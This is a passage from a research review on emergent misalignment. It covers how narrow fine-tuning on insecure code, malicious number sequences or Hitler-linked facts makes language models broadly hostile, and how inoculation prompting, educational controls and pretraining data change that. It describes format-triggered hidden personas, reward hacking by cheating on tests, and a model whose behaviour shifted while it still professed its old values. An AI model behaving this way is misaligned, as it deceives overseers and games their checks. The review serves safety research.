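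This could also explain a disagreement about timing. Evans reported that the gap between secure-code and insecure-code models appeared even earlier in training for pretrained-only models than for instruction-tuned ones, though he didn't know how robust this was. Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant gap soon after step 8 for the instruction-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.1. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, they still found none at step 36 of 40, in the run where one eventually appeared. A real gap would take longer to detect statistically with few completions to score.

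TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, is less affected by this problem. In both runs, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base did worse on it after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. In one run the decline began at the third step, when the model had made only 6% of its eventual progress in writing insecure code. This looks like a broad change outside programming, but it fits a careless programmer, who might also be careless about facts, as well as it fits a saboteur.

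Prose would be better training data for these tests than code, because a pretrained-only model that learned to give bad advice would still answer in sentences. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained their models on reckless medical advice, and all twelve open models, including the pretrained-only ones, became significantly more misaligned on the unfinished sentences. But some of those sentences concern human safety and welfare, so part of the change may just be the models doing what they were trained to do. On TruthfulQA, which is less similar to the training task, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base got worse but Qwen3-30B-Base did not.

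## Controls that keep the task and change the apparent intent

The secure-code and insecure-code datasets contain different programs, so a difference between models trained on them has two possible explanations. Bad code might itself make a model hostile, or the model might be responding to what the code implies about its author. Betley and colleagues designed the educational control to distinguish these explanations. It keeps the insecure programs unchanged but rewrites the requests so that the user asks for insecure code. Because the insecure and educational datasets contain the same responses, a difference in off-task behaviour should come from the kind of author each dataset implies.

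### One program, two requests

One of Betley and colleagues' examples asks for a function that copies a file. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an educational request is worded. The table puts the two together.

| | Insecure version | Educational version |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Write a function that copies a file | The same task, from a teacher who needs vulnerable code to show students on a secure coding course, with a note that the purpose is legitimate |
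| Response | `shutil.copy(source, destination)` and then `os.chmod(destination, 0o777)` | The same |

The last command is the flaw, since it opens the copied file to everyone. The teacher in the educational version wants this, but in the insecure version nobody asked for it and the response doesn't mention it. The educational requests vary in their wording and the reason they give.

On the simulator view, training on the educational data should do little to stop a model from simulating a helpful author. On the services view, neither dataset should affect answers about boredom or dinner parties.

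The original results, all from instruction-tuned GPT-4o, support the simulator view. Betley and colleagues found 20% misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but close to zero in the models trained on the educational dataset or on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 seven times on each of these two control datasets and also found misalignment close to zero on the same questions.

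The model that Betley and colleagues trained to stop refusing harmful requests fits the pattern too, since it didn't show the same broad hostility. Its training responses were harmful, but a user had always asked for the harm, so they suggest an assistant that is too obedient rather than one that secretly works against the user. In these experiments, a model became broadly hostile only when its training responses contained harm that nobody had requested, so harmful content alone isn't enough to cause the effect.

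The educational control can change the implied author only by changing the prompt, so the new intent always appears alongside a new cue, the mention of a class. A model might therefore learn to be malicious whenever someone mentions a class, and it would still pass the test because none of the eight test questions mention teachers or classes. The original result can't separate the effect of the intent from that of the cue.

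### Numbers from an evil source

Betley and colleagues also changed the source of some data without changing the training prompts. They instructed GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences it had produced. The sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911.

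The resulting models became misaligned, though how much depended on how the questions were formatted. Betley and colleagues asked the eight questions in their usual form, with formatting instructions at the end, and with formatting instructions at both the beginning and the end. The last form looked most like the training prompts and produced the most misalignment. For the control runs, GPT-4o wrote the sequences either with no system prompt or with one asking it to be a helpful assistant. Models trained on those sequences showed zero or near-zero misalignment on all three forms of the questions.

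This control is cleaner than the educational control in that its prompts contain no extra cue, but less clean in that its responses differ. A long run of 666s is fairly strong evidence about its author, and it may also push a model towards the hostile text in which that number tends to appear. The experiment shows that a task with no advice, opinions or code can still give a model a disposition, but it doesn't show that the model represented an evil author.

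Neither view easily explains the dependence on format. Two formatting instructions shouldn't matter much if the training simply made an evil author more probable everywhere, and the disposition shouldn't appear in answers about ruling the world if it belonged only to number sequences.

### Birds, composers and the date of the author

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on archaic bird names, gave nineteenth-century answers on other subjects. The experiment changed the century of the training data's apparent author rather than the author's intentions. Training a model on the same birds under their modern names isolates the author's effect, since the task is equally narrow but the data contain no hint of the nineteenth century. Old bird names are harmless, so damage to the model's safety training can't easily explain why it would also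 be out of date about technology or politics.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a second experiment from the same work, which used facts that are individually harmless. The dataset has 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions ask for the answer in an unusual format. After training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format. When a prompt did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

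A common author explains this well, because little else connects a taste for Wagner with misaligned answers to unrelated questions. But the training didn't make that author more probable in every context. The ordinary examples showed the model how to answer when the format was absent, and it learned to switch depending on the format. Marks and colleagues described this kind of switch with Alice and Bob.

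### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two groups independently published a training method that works much like the educational control, and both called their paper *Inoculation Prompting*. The training prompts include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and the developer removes this instruction when the model goes into use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added a statement to the training prompts that the model always speaks Spanish, the finished model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

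Tan and colleagues then tried the method on insecure code by adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example. This almost eliminated GPT-4.1's broad misalignment, and the model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. They counted answers scoring below 50 for alignment as misaligned, instead of using the usual cutoff of 30, so a lenient test does not explain the low rates.

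The simulator view predicts this success. An instruction to be malicious accounts for the flaws, so the data are no longer evidence that the assistant is malicious on its own initiative. Tan and colleagues describe this as "explaining away" the intent. On the services view, the instruction should make no difference to off-task answers, since training on code shouldn't have changed them anyway. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve intent, is that the model could tie its new behaviour to the instruction because it appears in every training example and in none of the test questions. In that case, any distinctive text should work in its place.

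A meaningless trigger string gave no protection, and neither did a placebo prompt telling the model that it writes code for users, that users often ask it for code, and that it is helpful outside code. A nearly identical prompt that also mentioned a habit of subtle errors did work. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, likewise found that irrelevant instructions, such as one against writing C#, worked much worse than instructions that asked for the bad behaviour.

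Tan and colleagues also showed that a prompt can gain this effect through training. They first taught the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to speak German as Alice and Spanish as Bob, then trained it on German answers. When the prompt for those answers described a helpful assistant, Bob began speaking German too. When the prompt said that the model was Alice, Bob kept speaking Spanish. The Alice prompt gave this protection only if the first stage had already taught the model to speak German as Alice. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker effect.

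### Why an expected answer changes less

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculated response is less surprising, so training has less need to change the model. The loss formula shows why this is plausible. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, and *s* is the score from which it calculates that probability, then:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s} = p - 1$$

Training on a flawed line pushes its score upwards. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the model already gives the line. Suppose an instruction raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.95. The push then falls from 0.98 to 0.05, a factor of about 20. This doesn't require the model to reason about intentions, though the model could expect the flaw only because it understood the instruction.

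Wichers and colleagues found some support for this in instruction-tuned models. They measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training and how well it prevented the model from learning that behaviour. The correlation between the two was 0.57 for cheating on programming tests, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The figure for toxic replies comes from a pretrained-only model.

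Other results suggest that the method can depend more on particular words than on what the prompt implies about an author. In Tan and colleagues' tests, prompts containing "malicious" reduced misalignment to nearly zero, while "You are evil" was significantly less effective. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave" to "Respond" in one instruction made it much less effective. Neither difference in wording would much change what a person inferred about who wrote the code.

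Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers. After training on the lists, a fresh copy of the model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding a prompt about loving owls during training prevented this increase. A prompt about hating owls also prevented it, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl" rather than acquiring a preference. Data can therefore pass on something that looks like a disposition without the model selecting an author who has it. Some of the effect of the evil numbers may have arisen in the same way.

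### A model on which the control failed

The clearest contrary evidence comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf trained it on Betley and colleagues' insecure and educational datasets and collected 400 answers to the eight standard questions under each condition. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of the insecure-code models' answers were misaligned, compared with between 4.5% and 8.0% for the educational models. The educational models therefore gave more misaligned answers, the reverse of the result in GPT-4o, though the difference may not be real.

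The reversal may well be noise, since 1.8% of 400 is only seven answers and the two ranges overlap. Nadaf's judge model also favored a few scores, as judge models usually do. The educational models' misalignment is harder to dismiss, because they should have stayed close to the original model's zero if the request had fully accounted for the flaws.

Nadaf did find a difference in the expected direction at the very start of training. He took a set of off-task prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length, and defined the margin *M* as the average log-probability of the misaligned answers minus that of the aligned ones. He then calculated how the first training step on a dataset *D* would change it:

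$$R_1[D] = \langle \nabla M, u_D \rangle, \qquad u_D = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L_D)$$

Here *L<sub>D</sub>* is the loss on the dataset, *u<sub>D</sub>* is the direction in which the first step moves the weights, and the angle brackets measure how much that direction agrees with the one that raises the margin. A positive result means the step favours the misaligned answers.

The same code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers when nobody had asked for the flaws. The insecure data scored higher than the educational data on 69% of 75 groups of prompts, which is very unlikely to be chance, but the difference was only about 7% of the score the two datasets had in common. That common part apparently has little to do with bad intentions, because ordinary friendly chat data scored higher than insecure code (0.0233 against 0.0192 on a standardised scale). After 375 steps of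 training, the small difference between the insecure and educational data no longer showed in what the model wrote.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations of broad change, inference and accumulation. The inference account is close to the simulator view. On the accumulation account, training changes whatever weights help with the task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour. The educational control was among the best reasons to prefer inference, because both datasets teach the same code. The written answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct don't support this argument, but Nadaf's work on a persona subspace inside the network gives other reasons to prefer inference.

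Differences between the models could explain the conflict. Betley and colleagues report that insecure code makes GPT-4.1 misaligned about half the time, GPT-4o much less often, and weaker models hardly at all. If a model learns little about the author from unexplained flaws, the educational requests have little misalignment to prevent. Larger models may also be better at noticing that a flaw looks deliberate, or that a request excuses it. Training several sizes of one model family on the same two datasets would show whether the control begins to reduce misalignment as the models get larger.

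### Misalignment that returns in a familiar context

Even in GPT-4.1, where the educational control appears to work, some misalignment remains. When Tan and colleagues gave educational models the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" and asked the standard questions, the models occasionally gave misaligned answers. The original model gave none under the same prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues studied this more thoroughly in April 2026. They call it conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves well on the usual questions but badly when a prompt resembles its training data. They tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data into the training set, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three could leave conditional misalignment behind. Their tests of inoculation included educational data, where the excuse varies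 from example to example.

The educational models received each standard question inside a message from someone preparing class materials. The message asked for an answer without intentional errors and mentioned legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1's misalignment rose from near zero to 7.1%, and one answer said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message, so the message alone doesn't cause the problem. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. The original conclusion about the educational control was based on GPT-4o, and it holds up better for that model than for GPT-4.1.

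The GPT-4.1 result is a problem for the simplest version of the simulator view. If the educational data had selected a helpful author who writes flawed code for teachers, mentioning a class should have brought out that author, but it brought out some hostility instead. One possible reason is that the requests only partly excuse the responses. A careful expert would probably add a warning or an explanation for the students, and these responses contain only code. A user who insists that a request is legitimate may also resemble someone trying to talk a chatbot into misbehaving, which would make the assistant who complies look less innocent.

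The prompts that bring back misalignment in inoculated models are often harmless, and some mean the opposite of the original instruction. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt also gave misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues told them to be truth-seeking or honest. For the Hitler data, they used an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back often.

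The meaning of a prompt seems to matter during training, since placebo prompts don't protect a model. But later, a loose resemblance to the training prompts seems to be enough to bring the bad behaviour back. This may be because an instruction rarely explains all of the bad behaviour, and training ties the rest to whatever else is distinctive about the prompts.

An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues supports this. They told a model to answer trivia questions incorrectly, then trained GPT-4.1 on the answers with the same instruction in place. When Qwen3-32B had written the false answers, repeating the instruction after training made 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6%, and prompts that were only similar to the instruction had no effect. Presumably an instruction best explains the answers a model itself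 gives to it, so there was less unexplained behavior for GPT-4.1 to associate with the prompt. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

Conditional misalignment appears only in certain contexts, but in those contexts a model can give harmful advice or express extreme views on subjects unrelated to the training data. This matters for Drexler's containment claim, which relies on a service receiving only task inputs. If the contract summariser's bad dispositions were tied to contracts, a filter that admitted only contracts would keep the model in the context where those dispositions were strongest. The developer could ask it hundreds of questions about boredom and dinner parties without seeing a problem, because none of them would mention contracts.

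### Intent or cue?

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't mention intent for why some prompts confine a behaviour. They propose that an instruction-tuned model has a default persona which influences its behaviour under every prompt. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default changes the default too, so the new behaviour spreads. If the prompt evokes a very different persona, training mostly changes behaviour under that prompt.

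To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours, including sycophancy and a habit of mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. That gave 120 models. For each one, they measured how narrow the result was:

$$\Delta(s) = B(s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} B(s_j)$$

*B(s)* is how strongly the model shows the behaviour under its training prompt *s*, and the sum averages the same measure over *n* other prompts. A high value means the behaviour stays with the training prompt. Before the training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the network's internal activity from its usual state. Prompts that moved it further tended to give narrower behaviour, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

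They also changed the distance directly. They taught a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would with no system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under that prompt. The gap between the playful prompt and the others fell from 26.0 to 5.6. For the goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

This bears on the educational control because a lesson in computer security, or an instruction to be malicious, may be far from a model's default. The model would then behave badly only when given that kind of prompt, whether or not the prompt excused the behaviour. A request from a pirate might limit the bad behaviour as well as a request from a teacher. However, Zhao and colleagues changed system prompts, while the educational dataset changes the user's message, so their measurements may not apply to it.

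Distance from the default probably isn't the whole explanation either. Tan and colleagues' placebo and their successful prompt about subtle errors were almost the same text, and both described a model that is helpful outside code. One is unlikely to be much further away than the other, though nobody seems to have measured this.

The controls are good evidence that apparent intent affects how far a disposition spreads in GPT-4o, and somewhat weaker evidence in GPT-4.1. Unrequested flaws produced broad hostility and requested ones mostly didn't, and the inoculation prompts that worked were the ones that mentioned the bad behaviour. These results are difficult to explain if models learn only the task. But they don't show that an innocent request keeps the model's character from changing for the worse. In GPT-4.1, some misalignment was tied to a cue that the standard questions lacked, so it didn't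 show up in the answers to them.

A better control would keep the classroom cue and change only the intent. A teacher could ask for examples of safe code to show a class and receive the insecure programs anyway. These requests would have the same classroom setting and legitimate purpose as the educational ones, but they wouldn't justify the flaws. If intent matters, a model trained on this dataset should become much more hostile in its answers to the standard questions than one trained on the educational dataset. If the classroom is only a cue, both models should behave well until someone mentions a class.

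### What is missing for pretrained-only models

Almost all of these results come from models that were already instruction-tuned assistants, including the results from the educational control, the refusal-removed comparison, the number sequences, the bird names and the tests of conditional misalignment. No one appears to have published an educational control on a pretrained-only model.

The nearest substitute is in Wichers and colleagues' work on inoculation, two parts of which used the pretrained-only Qwen-2-7B. In one, they fine-tuned it on programming solutions that cheated by returning the expected answer to a visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to cheat in this way, the model cheated less afterwards and solved more problems properly. Two of the four instructions left it better at the task than before training, even though every training solution was a cheat.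 They think it still learned correct syntax and the habit of following instructions. Four unrelated instructions worked much worse.

The other experiment used a model trained on persuasive, toxic replies to Reddit posts. Four of five instructions asking for a mean or harassing reply during training made the model less toxic than one that had received only a safety instruction at test time. These experiments show that the meaning of a request can affect what a pretrained-only model learns. But they measured cheating and toxicity only on the trained tasks, so they don't show whether the model's character changed on other subjects.

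The programming experiment also complicates the idea that inoculation works by making bad answers less surprising. None of the instructions led the pretrained-only model to cheat before training, probably because it wasn't yet used to following instructions, yet they still worked as inoculation. The instructions may have made cheating more probable, but by too little to show in the samples. Or the model may have learned to follow instructions early in fine-tuning, after which the request could explain the remaining examples.

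An educational control on a pretrained-only model would be worth running because the explanations could differ in what they predict there. The simulator view predicts that the reason for a request will matter at least as much as it does in an assistant, since pretraining gives the model extensive training in inferring authors and no settled character to constrain it. The large effect of the speaker's name on Betley and colleagues' pretrained-only models is consistent with this prediction. Zhao and colleagues' explanation gives no clear prediction, because it depends on a default assistant persona that a pretrained-only model largely lacks. Hewitt and colleagues' finding that such models learn to answer general requests from fine-tuning on almost any task suggests that they could acquire a default persona during fine-tuning. The first few hundred examples might then matter more than the rest,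 which a developer could test by putting the educational requests at either the beginning or the end of training.

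## Experiments that change the pretraining data

On the simulator view, the prior probability of a type of author should depend partly on how often that type appears in the pretraining text. Researchers can therefore test the view by making one type of author rarer or more common in pretraining, fine-tuning every model on the same narrow task, and seeing whether the models' characters differ.

The size of the expected effect depends on how well the task data distinguish the authors. Suppose extra pretraining text makes author *a* *r* times as probable relative to author *b*, but each fine-tuning example is λ times as likely under *b*. The number of examples needed to cancel *a*'s head start is

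$$n = \frac{\log r}{\log \lambda}$$

In the earlier worked example, where λ was about 3.2, making careless programmers a hundred times as common would delay the shift toward the saboteur by only four examples. But if both authors are equally likely to write the task data, λ is 1, and no amount of that data can overcome the more common author's initial advantage. Pretraining frequencies should therefore matter a lot when the task data are ambiguous and very little otherwise.

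### Filtering and adding text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary text. For another, a keyword filter removed most text about AI, along with stories of robots and other non-human minds behaving badly. The filter flagged 9.30% of the main pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents. The last two models got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

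The researchers then told each pretrained-only model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. One question was whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from a textbook.

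| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents didn't cover. Documents about badly behaved AIs had a much smaller effect. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 51% may not reflect any preference for misaligned actions. Still, the experiment shows that pretraining text can change how a pretrained-only model predicts an AI assistant will act.

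### Four kinds of pretraining, one result

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same assistant training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The differences shrank but didn't disappear. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs chose misaligned actions on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. Oddly, the model pretrained on extra text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one with ordinary pretraining.

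Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three narrow datasets of harmful advice, covering medicine, finance and extreme sports. Each dataset made all four models misaligned on the standard eight questions. The rates of misalignment varied, but no kind of pretraining led to consistently lower rates than the others. After training on risky financial advice, even the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" to someone who wanted to rule the world.

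This null result doesn't refute author selection, because the formula gives little reason to expect a different one. On the article questions, the documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the odds of a misaligned choice from about 0.82 to 0.10, a factor of roughly eight. If harmful advice distinguished authors as well as the flawed programs did in the worked example, two examples would cancel that reduction. This is only a rough guide, but an eightfold change could survive a whole dataset of harmful advice only if the advice were very weak evidence about its author.

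The result weakens the stronger claim that how often an author appears in pretraining determines what narrow fine-tuning produces. A developer can't rely on pretraining text about well-behaved AIs to protect a model from bad task data.

The filter targeted text about AIs and other non-human minds, so the data still contained plenty of human swindlers and bigots for fine-tuning to select. After training on bad medical advice, the model pretrained on the filtered data said that men should make most decisions, an opinion it could easily have learned from human writers. The experiment changed the model's prior for hostile AIs much more than its prior for hostile people.

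The narrow fine-tuning appears to have started from models that had already been through assistant training. Training on the same millions of conversations may have made the four characters more alike. They still differed clearly on the article questions, so this probably doesn't explain the whole result. Tice and colleagues have released their models, and repeating the narrow fine-tuning on the versions that had only been pretrained would show whether assistant training hid an effect.

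### When the task data leave a choice

Pretraining-style text has a much larger effect when the task data fit two characters equally well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the pretrained-only Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents explaining the same taste in cheese. One copy's documents attributed it to a preference for affordable things, and the other's to pro-American values. They then trained both models on the same chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

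The first model then favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The documents alone had a weaker effect, so the chats about cheese helped bring out the wider values. This is strong evidence against the claim that narrow data give narrow dispositions, because the two models developed different broad dispositions after training on the same narrow data. However, the documents explicitly connected the cheeses to the values, whereas a model fine-tuned to summarise contracts would have to learn any such connection from ordinary text.

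Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much contrary evidence it takes to override a prior of this kind. They trained copies of the pretrained-only GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose ships for trading runs. The dispatchers follow a charter of rules in one version of the data and maximise profit in the other. After some general instruction training, each model was trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit version chose profit 92% of the time.

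They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with choices that only the opposite motive would explain. The first model now followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. The formula predicts roughly this result, because the other 8,028 examples are equally likely under both motives and only the 164 count as evidence.

After the 164 profit-seeking examples, the charter model followed the charter less often as doing so became more expensive, which looks more like a compromise between the motives than a switch from one character to the other. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

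Baines and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on some of a character's traits produces its other traits, as in the earlier example of John, the fictional assistant. The charter has seven rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Earlier training on documents about the charter raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two from 19% to 53%, but raised it only from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma-3-27B. The improvement was smaller still when the documents described those two rules without giving examples of models following them. Some of the character's other traits appeared, but less reliably than a simple account of author selection would suggest.

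### Making a narrow author more common

For a developer who wants a narrow change, the important ratio is between authors who behave badly everywhere and authors who behave badly only on the task. Tice and colleagues' documents described AIs that were either good or bad, so they may have barely changed this ratio. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) came closer to changing it. It used about 56,000 generated documents on reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating, such as by ending a program before its tests can run. The documents presented reward hacking as a useful way to expose weak tests and as compatible with good values. In effect, they described an author who cheats on tests but otherwise behaves well.

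Jose and Stastny trained the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents and then used reinforcement learning on programming problems that rewarded cheating. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking and kept doing so when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it became more broadly misaligned than models not trained on the documents. On a scale where higher is worse, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Putting the same idea in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent broad misalignment.

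Documents worked better when they introduced a new association. When Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, models that learned to cheat adopted those stances. The researchers conclude that such documents can add an association more easily than override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This fits the simulator view if ordinary pretraining text contains far more dishonest cheats than harmless ones. It doesn't explain why trying to override the existing link made matters worse. The researchers suspect that the documents used for this strengthened the link.

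Other work also suggests that a model may not adopt the character a document describes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported training models about the size of its o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents, then giving them reasoning training without any safety examples. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, documents about well-behaved AIs still gave better results than documents about badly behaved ones. On most tests of ordinary chat, the two kinds of documents gave similar results, and both did at least as well as no documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply make alignment more prominent. It didn't fine-tune these models on a narrow task, so the result concerns only how long a prior lasts.

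The format of the text may matter too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written documents connected with misaligned personas didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on requests and responses made from the same content did. How often a character appears in pretraining may therefore matter less than whether it appears answering requests.

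### A world with two answers

Pretraining large models on dozens of data mixtures is too expensive, so Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, on invented sequences of steps. In each task, the model must give some part of a sequence, and there are two valid answers. In one task, these are the last step and the first. The researchers labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither is better.

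Four models differed only in how much of their pretraining data used the misaligned variant, from 32.5% to 100%. Each then trained for 3,000 steps on the aligned variant in every task, as a stand-in for assistant training. Finally, each trained for eight steps on the misaligned variant in one task and one domain (the artificial equivalent of a subject such as medicine).

For the easiest task, the pretraining share made little difference, and the misaligned variant appeared in 15% to 18% of answers outside the trained task. For the hardest task, this figure rose from 7% to 15% as the share rose from 32.5% to 100%. The spread also grew from 20% to 37% of the change on the trained task itself. Askin and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure matters most for tasks the model hasn't learned well. These figures appear to count every misaligned answer, so some of those answers may come from pretraining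 rather than the last eight steps.

The experiment is a weak test of author selection because the artificial world has no authors. The variant was drawn separately for each example, so using the misaligned variant in one task gave no information about which variant would appear in the next. A better test would keep the misaligned share at 50% and change who produces it. In one world, half the authors would always use the misaligned variant, and in the other, every author would use both at random. The simulator view predicts that misalignment would spread much more across tasks in the world with consistent authors.

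### What remains from pretraining

If narrow fine-tuning draws on characters from pretraining, a fine-tuned model might do worst on the same questions as its pretrained-only version. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the two versions' scores, which gives this some support. On the 24 questions from the original emergent misalignment work, the average was 0.28, but none of the 16 individual correlations was significant, which is unsurprising with so few questions. The models' internal activity on each question before narrow fine-tuning also predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores.

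These results may reflect the questions more than what the models inherited. Askin and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave more misaligned answers to questions that leave more room for a coherent harmful reply. Such questions could lower almost any model's scores, which would create a correlation even between two models with nothing else in common. Zhang and colleagues suggest a good control, comparing each fine-tuned model with a pretrained-only model from a different family. But their fine-tuned models had been through assistant training and the pretrained-only ones answered in a different format, both of which could have weakened a real connection.

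Fine-tuning can select an existing character only if the model already represents it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when such representations form. At 17 points in OLMo-3-7B's pretraining, they prompted the model to write about a character with some trait, such as a wish to harm people, and about one with the opposite trait. They subtracted the model's average internal activity in the second case from that in the first to get a direction for the trait, called a persona vector. They then tested whether adding this vector to the model's activity strengthened the trait in other text.

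Usable directions for some traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Evil developed quickly, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones (1 would mean identical), but they could already shift the behaviour of the finished, instruction-tuned model. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, except that most of its evil directions from earlier in pretraining had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned version.

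Moskvoretskii and colleagues show that some of the characters are available before any fine-tuning, but they don't show that narrow fine-tuning selects them. Their result may help explain why all four of Tice and colleagues' models became misaligned. If a model can learn to represent malice from a tiny fraction of ordinary text, it would still have enough examples after the text about AI was removed.

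## Evidence from inside the network

A model's answers can't fully show how narrow fine-tuning changed it, because a malicious model and a confused one might write the same sentence. Researchers have therefore compared networks' internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and have altered that activity to see how the answers change.

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token it processes. These numbers are the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct each list has 5,120 of them, so it marks a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to properties of the text, such as sarcasm, and others, like the persona vectors already described, to character traits. Researchers test a direction *v* by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations *h* while the model writes. They can also remove a subspace,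 a small set of directions, by deleting the part of *h* that lies in it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Here α sets the strength of the steering, and the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds directions without labelled examples. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

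### Inference and accumulation

The two explanations of broad change that Nadaf contrasts, inference and accumulation, differ in what they expect to find inside the network. On the inference account, the model revises an internal estimate of the author that it uses on every subject. Accumulation needs no such estimate, only weights that affect both the task and other behaviour. If *L<sub>D</sub>* is the loss on the task data and ℓ is the loss on an unrelated example, a small gradient step of size η changes ℓ by about

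$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell \cdot \nabla L_D$$

Training on one example leaves an unrelated example unaffected only if the two examples' gradients are perpendicular. Otherwise training affects both, even if nothing in the network represents an author.

Neither account supports the services view, because both allow narrow data to have broad effects. If the inference account is right, a developer could try to predict those effects by asking what sort of person would write the training data. That question may not help if the accumulation account is right, because a model trained to summarise contracts might become rude for reasons unrelated to lawyers.

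According to Nadaf, the inference account predicts that the link between the task and broad behaviour exists before training, and that blocking one particular subspace stops the change from spreading. It also predicts that a fixed amount of bad data has more effect when it covers more subjects. A link that exists before training is weak evidence, though, because weights that serve several behaviours do too. It matters more whether the link runs through something that represents a kind of character.

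### A feature for toxic characters

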